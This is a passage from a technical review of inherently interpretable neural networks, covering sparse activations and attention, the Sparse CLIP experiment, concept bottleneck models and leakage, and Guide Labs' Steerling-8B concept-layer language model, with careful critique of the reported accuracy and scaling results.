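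ReLU can also save time because when a unit's output is zero, the processor can skip the weights that carry it to the next layer. An L1 penalty during training can make zeros more common. But the processor must first calculate each unit's weighted sum to determine whether the output is zero, and in a simple feed-forward block, these sums account for half of the multiplications. Even if 95% of the units are zero, the block still needs about 52% of the original multiplications unless another network predicts the zeros in advance. The zeros are also scattered, which makes them hard for ordinary processors to exploit.

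Many language models instead use gated units, which multiply each value by a learned gate. Gao and colleagues note in their survey of interpretable language models that these gates select some features and suppress others without enforcing strict sparsity. A small gate value shrinks a feature but doesn't set it to zero, much like SoLU before normalisation.

The success of mixture-of-experts models shows that sparsity does not always reduce accuracy. It is much weaker evidence that a model can be understandable without predicting worse, because choosing two large experts for a token still leaves thousands of units active inside them.

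### Experts and their units

A model would be easier to interpret if each expert handled one recognisable subject, such as chemistry or French. The usual training method discourages this. Gao and colleagues point out that developers generally optimise experts and routers to balance the load, so that each expert processes a similar share of the text. But subjects don't occur equally often. If each token goes to one of 64 experts and the load is perfectly balanced, each expert handles about 1.6% of the text. An expert for a subject that makes up only 0.1% of the text must therefore also handle unrelated material.

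Mack and colleagues explain that experts are load-balanced because loading an expert's weights from memory is worthwhile only if enough tokens use them. Interpretable features should instead be used unevenly, since many meaningful concepts are rare and should activate their features rarely. This is another reason the ParityTransformer calculates its feature directions rather than loading them.

Later evidence also suggests that ordinary experts aren't interpretable units. Korznikov and colleagues, citing Guo and colleagues (2026), say that the active units of mixture-of-experts models remain polysemantic. Routing isn't random, however. Gao and colleagues describe analyses in which layers had distinct routing patterns and altering the routes could change a model's behaviour.

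Some designs are meant to make the units inside the experts easier to interpret. MoE-X (2025) replaces the smooth activation functions in its experts with ReLU, which encourages sparse activations and helps separate features. The model is then sparse at two levels, because the router chooses a few experts and only some of their units are active. MONET and MxD (both 2025) instead build hundreds of thousands of small experts from a compact set of shared parameters, so that one expert can correspond to one feature.

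The survey supports interpreting small units rather than whole experts, but it gives no measurements of how much accuracy these designs lose or how clear their units are. According to the survey, having very many experts also makes training more sensitive to imbalance, which leaves some experts underused, similar to the dead units in the widest Sparse Transformers.

### Sparse attention by further training

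All these designs leave attention dense, and circuit tracing also takes attention as given. Even if every feature has a clear meaning, information can reach it from many positions through many attention heads. Draye and colleagues trained two finished models further to make their attention sparse. Both kept less than 0.5% of their attention links, and loss rose by about 0.02 for GPT-2 and 0.04 for OLMo-7B, give or take 0.01. A rise of 0.04 means that the probability the model gives the correct next token falls by about 4% on average, for example from 0.50 to 0.48. The sparse OLMo also kept most of its performance on a range of benchmarks, which matters because a model can have a good average loss and still lose a skill that depends on a few rare links, such as looking up a name mentioned much earlier in a text.

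Barez and colleagues take these results to suggest that much of what attention normally does is redundant. They also report that sparse links simplify traced circuits, because fewer components carry one feature's influence to another. The benefit thus extends beyond the attention patterns to the feed-forward features they connect.

Removing over 99% of attention links seems to reduce accuracy much less than allowing only a few active units. One possible reason is that a unit stores part of what the model can recognise, while many attention links carry little that the model needs. But the experiments also differ in that Draye and colleagues started from good dense models, as pruning does, whereas the Sparse Transformer and the ParityTransformer were trained under their constraints from the start.

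There is some evidence that models can be trained with sparse attention from the start. Barez and colleagues describe SPARTAN, a 2025 model by Lei and colleagues that learns how objects in a scene affect one another. Lei and colleagues penalized the number of attention links while constraining the model's prediction loss to match a dense model's. Each object may interact with only a few others at a time, so sparse links suit this task unusually well, and a language model trained from scratch in the same way might lose more accuracy.

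## Sparse image-text models: the Sparse CLIP experiment

In an ICLR 2026 paper, Qin and colleagues report training an image-text model that sets more than 99% of its output values to zero and classifies images about as accurately as a dense one. This result is one of the most direct challenges to the belief that sparse training reduces accuracy.

The Sparse CLIP experiment started from CLIP, a model OpenAI introduced in 2021. CLIP has two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. The encoders learn from web images and their captions through contrastive training. Each training step compares every image in a large batch with every caption by cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for embeddings at right angles. It then adjusts both encoders to make each image more similar to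 its own caption than to the other captions, and each caption more similar to its own image than to the other images. The trained model can classify a photograph "zero-shot", meaning without further training, by comparing it with the names of the possible classes and choosing the most similar one.

### Two changes to the last layer

Each CLIP encoder ends with a projection, a matrix of weights that turns the encoder's internal result into the embedding. Qin and colleagues changed only this step. They applied ReLU to the projection's output, so no value in the embedding can be negative, and made the output much wider. In their large models, it grew 72-fold, from 768 values to 55,296, the most they could fit on processors with 80 gigabytes of memory. They had first tried borrowing more from SAEs, including TopK and a penalty for poor reconstruction, but found that ReLU and the wider output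 were enough.

Everything below the projection remains dense, so, as with ProtoPNet, a user can see which features the model detected in a photograph but not how it detected them.

### Why non-negative features become sparse

Neither change sets a target for the number of zeros. Zeros appear because non-negative features can't cancel each other out. For example, the embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a similarity of zero although neither contains a zero, because the products 1 and −1 cancel. If no value can be negative, two embeddings have zero similarity only when no feature is active in both. Contrastive training pushes unrelated images and captions towards low similarity, so the features for dogs have to be inactive in the embedding of a lorry picture.

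Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*, made this argument precise for models that learn from images alone by matching altered copies of the same picture. They analysed a simplified contrastive loss:

loss = −2 · E[f(x)·f(x⁺)] + E[(f(x)·f(x⁻))²]

Here f(x) is the embedding of x, x⁺ is another copy of the same picture, x⁻ is an independently chosen picture, and E means the average. The first term rewards similarity between copies and the second penalises similarity between unrelated pictures.

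Now let A be a table with an entry P(x, x′)/√(P(x)P(x′)) for every two altered pictures. This measures how often x and x′ come from the same original, relative to how common each is. Let F be a table whose row for x is √P(x) · f(x). Multiplying out the squared difference gives:

‖A − FFᵀ‖² = loss + a constant

Contrastive training therefore looks for a table F that reproduces A when multiplied by itself. If F can't contain negative numbers, this becomes non-negative matrix factorisation, an older method that describes data as sums of parts, without subtracting any. Researchers had found that it divides pictures of faces into recognisable parts. For image-text training, the same reasoning gives two tables, one for images and one for captions.

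Wang and colleagues assume that every picture belongs to one or more hidden categories, such as breeds of dog. They prove that one of the best solutions then has a feature for each category, active only on pictures that might belong to it. If every category has at least one picture that belongs to no other, all the best solutions are the same except for the order and scale of their features. If negative values were allowed, rotating all the embeddings together would leave every similarity unchanged, so an individual feature would not have to represent anything in particular.

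The proofs assume ideal training and a different loss from CLIP's. They help explain why zeros appear and why the features might be meaningful, but they can't predict how accurate a real sparse model will be.

### The small experiments

Qin and colleagues first tested their changes on ViT-B/32, a small image encoder, with 15 million image-text pairs. They measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

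At the normal width of 512, adding ReLU lowered accuracy, as expected from the constraint and capacity arguments when the embedding isn't widened to compensate for sparsity. Widening the embedding then raised accuracy, but only with ReLU. The number of active features levelled off as the ReLU embedding grew, so a smaller percentage of them was active, whereas without ReLU all the features stayed active at every width.

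Qin and colleagues also compared three ways of producing zeros: ReLU, an L1 penalty, and TopK with K = 512. ReLU was clearly the most accurate. The L1 penalty and TopK sharply cut the number of active features from the start of training, but with ReLU the zeros built up gradually. The researchers think the early cuts left the model too little capacity while it was still learning.

Other work fits this explanation. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers also learned better when they started dense. *Conceptualizing Embeddings* (2026) describes a method for making existing image-text embeddings sparse, which also starts with many active values and reduces them in stages. But Qin and colleagues report only one value of K, and they don't report a version of TopK that lowers K gradually. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against sudden sparsity than against TopK itself.

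### Controlling sparsity with the logit scale

ReLU doesn't let a designer choose the number of active features. Qin and colleagues found an indirect control in the logit scale, a number s by which CLIP multiplies all its similarities before turning them into probabilities. The probability that CLIP gives to the right caption for an image is:

exp(s · similarity to the right caption) / sum of exp(s · similarity) over all captions in the batch

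A larger s turns small differences in similarity into large differences in probability. CLIP learns s during training, up to a cap set by the designer. Lowering the cap consistently reduced the number of active features, but at a cap of 20, accuracy also fell substantially.

The Sparse CLIP paper gives no complete theoretical explanation for this. One possible reason is the lead in similarity that the right caption needs over the wrong ones. The small experiments used batches of 32,768 pairs. If all the wrong captions are equally similar to an image, the right one needs a lead of about 10.4/s, where s is the scale, to receive a probability of 50%. That is 0.21 at a scale of 50, 0.26 at 40 and 0.52 at 20. With non-negative features, one way to widen the lead is for the image to share fewer active features with the wrong captions. At a cap of 20, the required lead may be too large for images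 that resemble each other.

### The large models

For the main experiment, Qin and colleagues used a larger encoder, ViT-L/14, and trained it for about six passes through MetaCLIP, a collection of 2.2 billion image-text pairs from the web. They compared two sparse models, "Sparse" with a cap of 50 and "Sparse+" with a cap of 40, with a dense baseline. On average, 0.66% of the 55,296 features were active in one sparse model (about 365) and 0.47% in the other (about 260).

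| | Dense | Sparse | Sparse+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active output values | 100% | 0.66% | 0.47% |
| Average of six general classification tests | 75.1% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
| ImageNet | 78.0% | 77.1% | 77.0% |
| ImageNet-A | 67.8% | 71.9% | 70.9% |
| Average of six fine-grained tests | 80.4% | 81.0% | 79.9% |
| Naming objects in marked boxes | 53.3% | 55.5% | 56.0% |
| Finding the right image for a caption | 45.5% | 43.7% | 41.8% |
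| Finding the right caption for an image | 62.7% | 59.9% | 57.0% |

The fine-grained tests involve distinguishing between similar categories, such as car models or flower species. In the box test, the model classifies an object whose position is already marked, as it would in an object-detection system.

The average classification scores support the claim that sparsity reduced accuracy little or not at all. But the first sparse model's lead on the general tests depends on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because earlier classifiers got them wrong. On the other five tests, the dense model averages 76.6% and the sparse model 76.4%. The sparse model also scored lower on ImageNet itself and on two of its variants, a newer test set and a set of sketches.

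Most of the lead on the fine-grained tests similarly comes from recognising types of aircraft, where the dense model scored 50.8%, Sparse 53.7% and Sparse+ 48.5%. The two sparse models differ only a little in sparsity, so their five-point gap suggests that this test is very sensitive to small changes in training.

Qin and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars for any of these models. A difference of 0.9 points on ImageNet is about 450 of its 50,000 test images, too many to attribute to the choice of test images. But training again with the same setup might have changed the score by a few tenths of a point or more, so the half-point lead in the overall average is best treated as a tie.

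They also connected each image encoder to Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, and tested the combined models on four sets of questions about images. Sparse beat the dense encoder on three of the four and Sparse+ on two. The pattern is uneven. On questions about diagrams, the dense encoder scored 67.2%, Sparse 66.4% and Sparse+ 70.6%. If sparsity helped with diagrams, Sparse, the milder version, probably should not have scored below the dense encoder. The results suggest that a language model can use sparse features about as well as dense ones, but don't establish an advantage.

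### The loss in retrieval

The abstract's claim that sparse training preserves performance fits classification much better than retrieval, the task of matching images to captions. On COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, both sparse models found the right match less often than the dense model, whether searching for images or captions, and the sparser of the two did worse in both searches. It ranked the right image first 3.7 percentage points less often than the dense model, a relative loss of about 8%. For captions, the gap was 5.7 points.

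Retrieval is the test closest to CLIP's training objective, so a sparse model that classifies as well as a dense one but matches captions less well may have lost some of what contrastive training is meant to teach.

Qin and colleagues suggest that few active features and a low logit scale make the model concentrate on the main subject of an image. COCO captions usually describe several things. A model can easily classify a photograph of a dog on a sofa beside a lamp from the dog alone, but if it represents the sofa and lamp weakly, it might confuse the photograph with other dog pictures. The improvement on marked boxes also fits this explanation, since each box contains one main object.

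The experiment can't show how much of this loss comes from sparsity, because the logit-scale cap changed along with the number of active features. A dense model trained with a cap of 40 or 50 would help separate the two effects. Qin and colleagues don't state the cap of their dense baseline.

### Extra width and extra weights

The sparse models use the same kind of encoder as the dense ones but are larger. Each wide projection has about 42 million weights (768 × 55,296), which adds 14% to the image encoder's parameters. The constraint argument therefore doesn't apply, because the dense model can't match every setting of the sparse model's weights. Qin and colleagues leave open whether the gains come from sparsity or from the additional parameters.

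Their small experiments answer part of this question. Widening the projection without ReLU also added parameters, and it didn't help. But those parameters could hardly have helped. Let x and y be the internal results of the image and text encoders, and W and V their projections. Without ReLU, the similarity before scaling is:

(Wx)·(Vy) = x·(WᵀV)y

In the large models, WᵀV is a 768 × 768 matrix however wide the embeddings are. Cosine similarity also divides by the lengths of the two embeddings, which allows a little more freedom, but a projection of width 1,536 can already produce every similarity that a wider one can.

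ReLU produces the zeros, and because it is non-linear, it also makes the extra width useful. A wide layer with a smooth non-linear function, which gives few exact zeros, would show whether the zeros themselves contribute anything. A dense model with 14% more parameters elsewhere would be another useful control.

The wide embeddings also need much more memory during training, because CLIP has to gather the embeddings of the whole batch to compare them. At two bytes per value, the embeddings for a batch of 32,768 images take up about 50 megabytes with 768 values each and 3.6 gigabytes with 55,296. After training, a sparse embedding can take up about as much space as a dense one, since storing 365 active values and their positions takes about 1,460 bytes, compared with 1,536 bytes for a dense embedding. The sparse model thus matches the dense one's classification accuracy with nearly equal storage.

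### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

Qin and colleagues also argue that their approach is better than explaining an already trained CLIP model with an SAE. They used an SAE from *Prisma*, an open toolkit for studying vision models (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025). Sonia Joseph worked on both projects. Replacing the original image features with the SAE's reconstruction lowered average accuracy from 57.5% to 56.6% on the general tests and from 71.1% to 69.5% on the fine-grained ones.

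These numbers measure something different from the sparse models' scores. An SAE leaves the original model's accuracy unchanged, and the drop reflects what the SAE's reconstruction leaves out. Joseph and colleagues also found cases in which inserting an SAE's output into a vision model lowered the model's loss.

The SAE was also trained for a ViT-B/32, a much smaller encoder than the sparse models' ViT-L/14, and only on ImageNet data. Each approach is measured against its own dense baseline, which makes the accuracy comparison fairer, but an SAE for a different encoder might lose more or less accuracy.

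To compare how understandable the features are, Qin and colleagues used a score called Clarity, from Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*. The idea is that a feature is easier to understand if the images that activate it resemble one another. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each feature, collect all the images on which its value exceeds 0.001. Ignore features with fewer than two such images.
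2. Measure the cosine similarity of every pair of these images, using OpenAI's original CLIP image encoder, and take the average.
3. Average the results over all the features.

If three images activate a feature and their pairwise similarities are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, the feature scores 0.6.

| | Clarity on ImageNet | Clarity on MetaCLIP | Active features per image, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset baseline | 0.485 | 0.422 | – |
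| Prisma SAE | 0.519 | 0.509 | 916 |
| Daujotas SAE | 0.521 | 0.450 | over 10,000 |
| Sparse | 0.549 | 0.542 | 469 |
| Sparse+ | 0.559 | 0.557 | 344 |

On ImageNet, Sparse+ exceeds the baseline by 0.074 and the Prisma SAE by 0.040. The sparse models also use more of their available features. About 86% of Sparse+ features were active on some ImageNet images, compared with 45% for the Prisma SAE.

But the version of Clarity in this comparison differs from the original, which uses only the images that activate a feature most strongly and crops them to the relevant part. Dreyer and colleagues tested their interpretability scores with more than 200 people and found correlations above 0.74 with human judgements. Those tests don't directly validate the version used here, which includes every weak activation.

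The change can affect the score a great deal. Suppose a feature responds strongly to 100 pictures of dogs and very weakly to 900 unrelated pictures. The original score would use only the dog pictures. The new one averages over all 1,000 pictures, and only 1% of the pairs contain two dog pictures. Counting weak activations is reasonable, since they also affect the model's output, but it favours models with fewer active features, so clarity becomes partly another measure of sparsity.

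The difference in encoders also matters because Dreyer and colleagues found that clarity varies with a network's architecture and tends to increase with more extensive training. A fairer test would compare Sparse CLIP with an SAE trained on the output of the dense ViT-L/14 baseline, with the same width and a similar number of active features as Sparse CLIP. Until someone runs that test, the scores show only that Sparse CLIP's features are clearer than those of two existing SAEs, not that sparse training generally produces clearer features than SAEs can.

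### Features shared by images and text

Most of the features in Sparse+ respond to both images and words. Qin and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study by Papadimitriou and colleagues, who applied SAEs to already trained CLIP models and mostly found features that respond to only one of the two.

A shared feature is easy to name from the words that activate it most. Qin and colleagues found these by running 98,619 English words through the text encoder. One feature responds to "dog" and to photographs, logos and written signs of dogs. Another responds to British city names and to pictures of British money, buildings and food. For most features, the words and images that activated them most were closely related.

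These names can still mislead readers about what a feature detects. One feature responds to the word "conjunctivitis" but also to some pictures of eye make-up, which it had represented earlier in training. Other features changed meaning completely as the model learned. One first represented goatee beards, then the actor Ryan Gosling, and finally the footballer David Beckham.

The team also used the shared features to change the combined image and language model's answers about a picture. They set the features for the correct subject to zero and raised those for another. Changing one or two features was often enough to move the answer towards the new subject, for example from a dog to a cat. Larger changes increasingly made the model produce long, broken responses.

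Post-hoc methods may also be able to recover shared features. Dhimoïla et al. (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, identified a part of the embedding space shared by images and text. Retrieval improved when they edited embeddings only within that part. Earlier SAEs may therefore have recovered shared features poorly because of how researchers trained them, rather than because of a limit of explaining finished models.

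### Other sparse vision models

No other group appears to have repeated the large Sparse CLIP runs. The closest thing to a replication is for the image-only method that Sparse CLIP builds on. Wang and colleagues trained dense and non-negative models on 100 ImageNet classes, three times each. About 90% of the non-negative features were zero on any one image. A simple classifier was right 68.9% of the time using these features and 66.8% using the dense ones. Repeat runs differed by much less than this gap.

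*Rectified LpJEPA* (Kuang, Dagade and colleagues, 2026) later compared the same two methods on 100 ImageNet classes and found a small loss of accuracy instead of a gain. The classifier scored 76.9% with the sparse features and 77.9% with the dense ones. Both methods were much more accurate than in the original experiment, so the training conditions evidently differed. Sparsity raised accuracy by two points in one laboratory and lowered it by one in another, which suggests that the effect is small and depends on the set-up.

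Kuang and colleagues also designed a method that lets the developer choose the share of zeros in advance, by pushing the features towards a distribution with that share. With about three-quarters of the values nonzero, their model scored 80.8%, compared with 79.5% for the corresponding dense method. With only 1% nonzero, it scored 71.9%. In a separate test on a smaller set of images, accuracy declined slowly until about 95% of the values were zero and then dropped sharply.

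Sparse CLIP is well past that point, with more than 99% zeros, yet its classification accuracy didn't collapse, possibly because the model is so wide. A layer of 2,000 features with 1% active has only 20 active features, while Sparse CLIP has about 260 with 0.47% active. The number of active features and the total number of features can matter more than the percentage of zeros.

The accuracy loss also depends on which layer the classifier uses. When Kuang and colleagues gave the classifier the dense layer below the sparse features, their sparsest model scored 82.7%, only about two points below the dense method's 84.8%. The encoder had kept most of the useful information, but the sparse layer passed on less of it. A developer could use the dense layer for accuracy and the sparse one for explanation, but the explanation would then describe features that the classifier didn't use.

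Sparse weights give a less encouraging result for vision. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) compared dense and pruned vision transformers and found that pruning divided the weights into more distinct modules. But the circuits behind individual classes had no fewer nodes, and they had fewer weights only because pruning had removed weights everywhere. At most levels, training a dense control further without pruning changed the measures about as much as pruning did.

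## Building named concepts into a language model

Qin and colleagues had to name Sparse CLIP's features after training, and some of the names were misleading. A developer can instead choose the concepts first and train the model to predict through them. This constrains what the features mean but doesn't necessarily limit how many are active, so it tests the broader belief that any interpretability constraint makes a model less capable.

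### Concept bottleneck models

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) studied image models that predict in two steps. One network turns the image into scores for a list of named concepts, and a second predicts the answer from those scores alone. For a knee x-ray, the concepts include bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the answer is the severity of arthritis. If a radiologist sees that the model has mistaken a flaw in the image for a bone spur, she can change the prediction by correcting that score.

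Training needs examples labelled with both the concepts and the answer, and the loss has a part for each:

total loss = task loss + λ · (sum of the concept losses)

With λ near zero, this is an ordinary network whose middle layer can represent anything. A larger λ forces the scores to match the concept labels. Koh and colleagues call this method joint training and compare it with two stricter ones. In sequential training, the first network learns only the concepts, and the second then learns to use its scores. In independent training, the second network learns from the true concept labels and receives the first network's scores only at test time.

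Earlier concept models were less accurate than ordinary networks, which according to Koh and colleagues led people to see a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Koh's team repeated the comparison with modern networks on 36,369 knee x-rays with ten concepts, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes such as wing colour.

| Model | X-ray grading error | Birds misidentified |
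|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Ordinary network that also learns the concepts | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The last row is the fairest baseline, because that network learns from the same concept labels but doesn't have to base its predictions on them. On x-rays, the joint bottleneck did about as well as this baseline. Radiologists use these ten concepts to assign the grade, so the list leaves out little that matters. On birds, the joint bottleneck made 3.7 more mistakes per 100 photographs than the baseline, and the two stricter bottlenecks made about eight more.

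None of these models has to be sparse, since a bird can have any number of the 112 attributes.

### Leakage

The joint model may have beaten the stricter ones on birds partly through leakage, where a concept's score carries information its name doesn't describe. Suppose crows and ravens both have black wings, and no other concept on the list separates them. If the concepts were strictly yes or no, the second network couldn't distinguish the two species. But if the first network gives "black wings" a score of 0.99 for ravens and 0.95 for crows, the second can use that difference to tell them apart.

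Training strongly favors this. Lowering a concept score from 0.99 to 0.95 raises the concept loss by about 0.04, which adds only 0.0004 to the total loss when λ is 0.01, the value Koh and colleagues used for birds. By comparison, guessing between two species adds a task loss of about 0.69.

Both scores count as correct, so a test of concept accuracy would miss the leak. The joint model's concept error on birds was 3.1%, slightly lower than the 3.4% of the other two. But if a user corrected the crow's score from 0.95 to 1, the model's prediction might change from crow to raven.

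Results for concept models therefore depend on how strictly training enforces the concepts. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), which uses the same two datasets, reports that its results depend heavily on λ.

Another way to recover accuracy is to add a side channel, which lets the second network use unnamed information alongside the concepts. Gao and colleagues, in their survey of interpretable language models, describe this as giving up some fidelity for capability. CB-LLM, one of the designs they cover, adds a side channel to a language model and trains that channel to contain no information about the named concepts. A side channel reduces the incentive for leakage, but users then need to know how much of each prediction passes through it.

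### Labelling a trillion tokens

Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models, used a similar design in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, published in August 2026. The main model has eight billion parameters, making this a much larger test than the image experiments.

No suitable list of concepts existed for general text, so the company made one. A language model wrote short tags for 44 million passages, which produced about 14 million different tags. The company grouped similar tags, discarded incoherent groups, had the language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. This left 33,732 concepts, ranging from broad subjects to tones of voice. A smaller model then used these concepts to label 1.5 trillion tokens of text, passage by passage.

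People checked the names by reading lists of words typical of each concept and rating how well different names fitted, on a scale of 1 to 5. The automatic names averaged 3.98, names written by other people averaged 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts averaged 2.72 or less. The ratings covered only 34 concepts, and in an earlier stage people found 17% of the word lists incoherent or noisy.

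Labelling also takes compute. Running a 0.6-billion-parameter model over 1.5 trillion tokens takes roughly 2 × 10²¹ operations, or 2–3% of the compute used to train the main model.

### The concept layer

In an ordinary transformer, the last layer produces a list of numbers, h, for each position in the text. A final matrix turns h into a score for every possible token. Guide Labs puts a concept layer between the two, which splits h into three parts:

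h = k + u + ε

Here k is the named part. Each named concept has its own direction, and k is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by a score between 0 and 1. The unnamed part, u, works the same way but has three times as many concepts, and nobody chooses their meanings in advance. The remainder, ε, is whatever k and u don't capture.

The final matrix is linear, so each part's contribution to a token's score can be calculated exactly. If the token "goal" has a score of 6.0, for instance, the concept of football might contribute 2.5, other named concepts 1.0, unnamed concepts 2.0 and the remainder 0.5.

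The three parts always add up to h, so in the finished model the layer doesn't remove any information. The ParityTransformer's bottleneck is stricter, because it passes on only what its features can represent. In Guide Labs' design, the constraint acts mainly during training, in four ways:

- A concept loss pushes the named scores towards the labels.
- A second loss trains the unnamed part to supply what the named part misses, and a third discourages overlap between the two.
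- Training randomly drops some of the remainder, so that the model learns not to rely on it.
- For part of the time, training replaces the model's concept scores with the true labels. This is meant to reduce leakage, because the later computation can't learn to use hidden information in scores it doesn't receive.

Guide Labs also tried removing the remainder in tests with models of about a billion parameters. This strict bottleneck made the models noticeably less capable, much as one did for the bird models, so the company kept the remainder.

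Only one part of the design is sparse. In the last stage of training before instruction tuning, the layer keeps the 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts with the highest scores and sets the rest to zero. At most 160 of about 135,000 concepts, or roughly 0.12%, are then active at any position. The remainder stays dense, as do the weights and attention links in the layers below.

### Comparing models at equal compute

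To measure the concept layer's effect on performance, Guide Labs trained four families of models across a roughly thousandfold range of compute. Two families were ordinary language models, which predict the next token. The other two were diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens in a text. Only one family of each kind had the concept layer. All four used the same text, optimiser and training schedule.

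The company used an IsoFLOP comparison, in which every model in a group is trained with about the same number of arithmetic operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations could train a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, or one with 400 million parameters on 2.5 billion. The loss is lowest at an intermediate size, because very small models lack capacity and very large ones see too little text. This minimum is an estimate of the best loss achievable with that budget.

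In each family, the company trained four to six model sizes at each of four compute budgets to find the best size for each budget. The two designs can then be compared at their own best sizes. The budgets include the concept layer's compute.

The results fit a simple formula:

best loss = a × C^α

C is the compute, a is a constant, and a more negative α means that the loss falls faster as compute grows.

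| Type of model | α without concepts | α with concepts | Fall in loss for ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 | −0.070 | 12.9% without, 14.9% with |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 | 11.5% without, 15.3% with |

For both types of model, the loss fell faster with the concept layer than without it, so any disadvantage from the layer shrank over the range tested. This is the main evidence against the idea that making models interpretable hurts their performance more as they grow.

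The "small, fixed" offset that Guide Labs reports is the change in the exponents, which is 0.010 for next-token models and 0.019 for diffusion models. It doesn't measure how much higher the loss will be at a given budget. The exponents suggest that the gap in loss was not small at first. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, they imply that the concept models' loss fell relative to the ordinary models' loss by about 7% for next-token models and 12% for diffusion models. Unless the concept models ended up with lower loss than the ordinary models, their loss must have started at least 7% and 14% higher, respectively.

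Much of this catching up occurs because Guide Labs used the same list of concepts at every size, which made the layer about 89% of all parameters in the smallest models but only 4% at eight billion parameters. The company acknowledges that this probably makes the concept models appear to improve faster than they would in the long run. The gap could stop shrinking once the layer is a negligible part of the model, and the study doesn't show how large the remaining gap would be.

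A second formula includes a limit that loss approaches as models and data grow, but its estimates of that limit are implausible if read literally. For next-token models, the estimates are 1.86 without concepts and 1.19 with them. The limit without concepts can't be higher, because an ordinary network of unlimited size could imitate any concept model. The estimates are also very uncertain. For diffusion models with concepts, the estimate is 1.94, with a 90% interval from about 0.14 to 2.47.

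The largest concept model provided a partial check on these trends. Its loss was 2.72, worse than the roughly 2.25 predicted by the simple formula and the 2.61 predicted by the second. The 0.11 gap from the second forecast means that the model gave the right token a probability about 10% lower than predicted, on average. This gap is the forecast's error, not the concept layer's effect on loss. Measuring that effect at this size would require training the same model without the layer.

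The concept models also learned from labels that the ordinary models didn't have. In Koh and colleagues' bird experiment, such labels reduced an ordinary network's error rate from 17.5% to 16.2%. If such labels also help language models, the study underestimates how much predicting through concepts reduces accuracy. An ordinary language model that also learned to predict the labels would be a better control.

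### Steerling-8B against other models

The largest concept model is Steerling-8B, a diffusion model that Guide Labs trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. The company compared it with the published scores of open models of similar size. The first column below shows the average score on seven tests of knowledge, common sense and mathematics. The second shows the average on six tests taken after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests.

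| Model | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6% | 33.6% |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2% | 27.9% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% | 37.4% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4% | – |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0% | 55.4% |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8% | 54.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 51.7% |

Guide Labs says Steerling comes within about 10% of these models on average, although the other models used 2 to 16 times as much compute. Before instruction tuning, the other six average 57.8%, so Steerling's score is about 11% lower in relative terms. It beats the two weakest but is 8 to 16 percentage points behind the other four. After instruction tuning, it is about 26% below the average of the other five.

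These gaps don't isolate the concept layer's effect on accuracy, because the models also differ in training text, compute and architecture. Steerling was trained with less compute, which should lower its scores even if the concept layer doesn't. LLaDA is the closest match, since it is also a diffusion model with eight billion parameters, but it too had more compute and different data.

In Guide Labs' own experiments, other training choices changed scores by more than most of the gaps in the table. Late in the main training run, the company hid too many tokens at a time, and scores fell on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. In a short follow-up experiment, changing only the number of hidden tokens raised the MMLU score from 28.0% to 41.6%. The original training text also contained little mathematics. After training on a further 150 billion tokens, with more mathematics and code and several other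 changes, Steerling's score on school mathematics problems rose from 14.0% to 44.4%.

The scaling study avoids most of these problems because it adds the concept layer to otherwise similar models. However, it adds the whole layer at once, so its results can't show how much of any accuracy loss comes from limiting the number of active concepts and how much comes from naming them.

### How much passes through the named concepts

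A side channel can make a concept model accurate by doing most of the work itself. Guide Labs measures what it calls concept contribution:

(|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |remainder|)

Each term is the size of that part's contribution to a token's score. Steerling averaged 87.6% before instruction tuning and 89.3% afterwards, so the remainder fell from 12.4% to 10.7%.

But this figure counts named and unnamed concepts together. A model that used none of the named concepts could still score close to 100%, because the unnamed part is trained to fill in whatever the named part misses. The unnamed part could account for anything from very little to most of the 87.6%. Until someone reports the two shares separately, Steerling's accuracy is weak evidence that a language model can predict well mainly through concepts people have named.

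The measure can also be high when contributions cancel out. Suppose the named concepts add 5.0 to a token's score, the unnamed ones subtract 4.9 and the remainder adds 1.0. Concept contribution is then 9.9/10.9, or 91%, although the remainder supplies nearly all of the final score of 1.1.

Leakage also remains possible. By the end of the additional training, the model relied entirely on its own concept scores, with no true labels mixed in, so it could again learn to encode extra information in those scores. The company measures how strongly the named and unnamed parts are related, and this measure rose from 1.55 to 2.86 after instruction tuning, indicating more overlap. But the company doesn't test whether a concept's score carries only what its name describes.

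For another measure, a language model judged whether the tokens that each concept promotes match the concept's name. Steerling scored 3.77 out of 5. This score may be too generous because the judge, Mistral Small 3.1, had also named the concepts.

The named concepts have some effect on what Steerling writes. When the company amplified a concept inside the model, the concept appeared more strongly in the text than when a prompt described it, but the text was less fluent. On a combined score with a maximum of 2, amplification scored 1.15 after the additional training, while prompting an earlier version of the model scored 1.16.

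Guide Labs has a commercial interest in these results because it offers Steerling through its own product, and it also chose the interpretability measures and ran the tests. It has released the base and instruction-tuned models with the tools for tracing concepts, so other researchers can separate the named and unnamed contributions, or remove the unnamed part and see how much Steerling can still do.

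## Does sparsity imposed in training make a model easier to understand?

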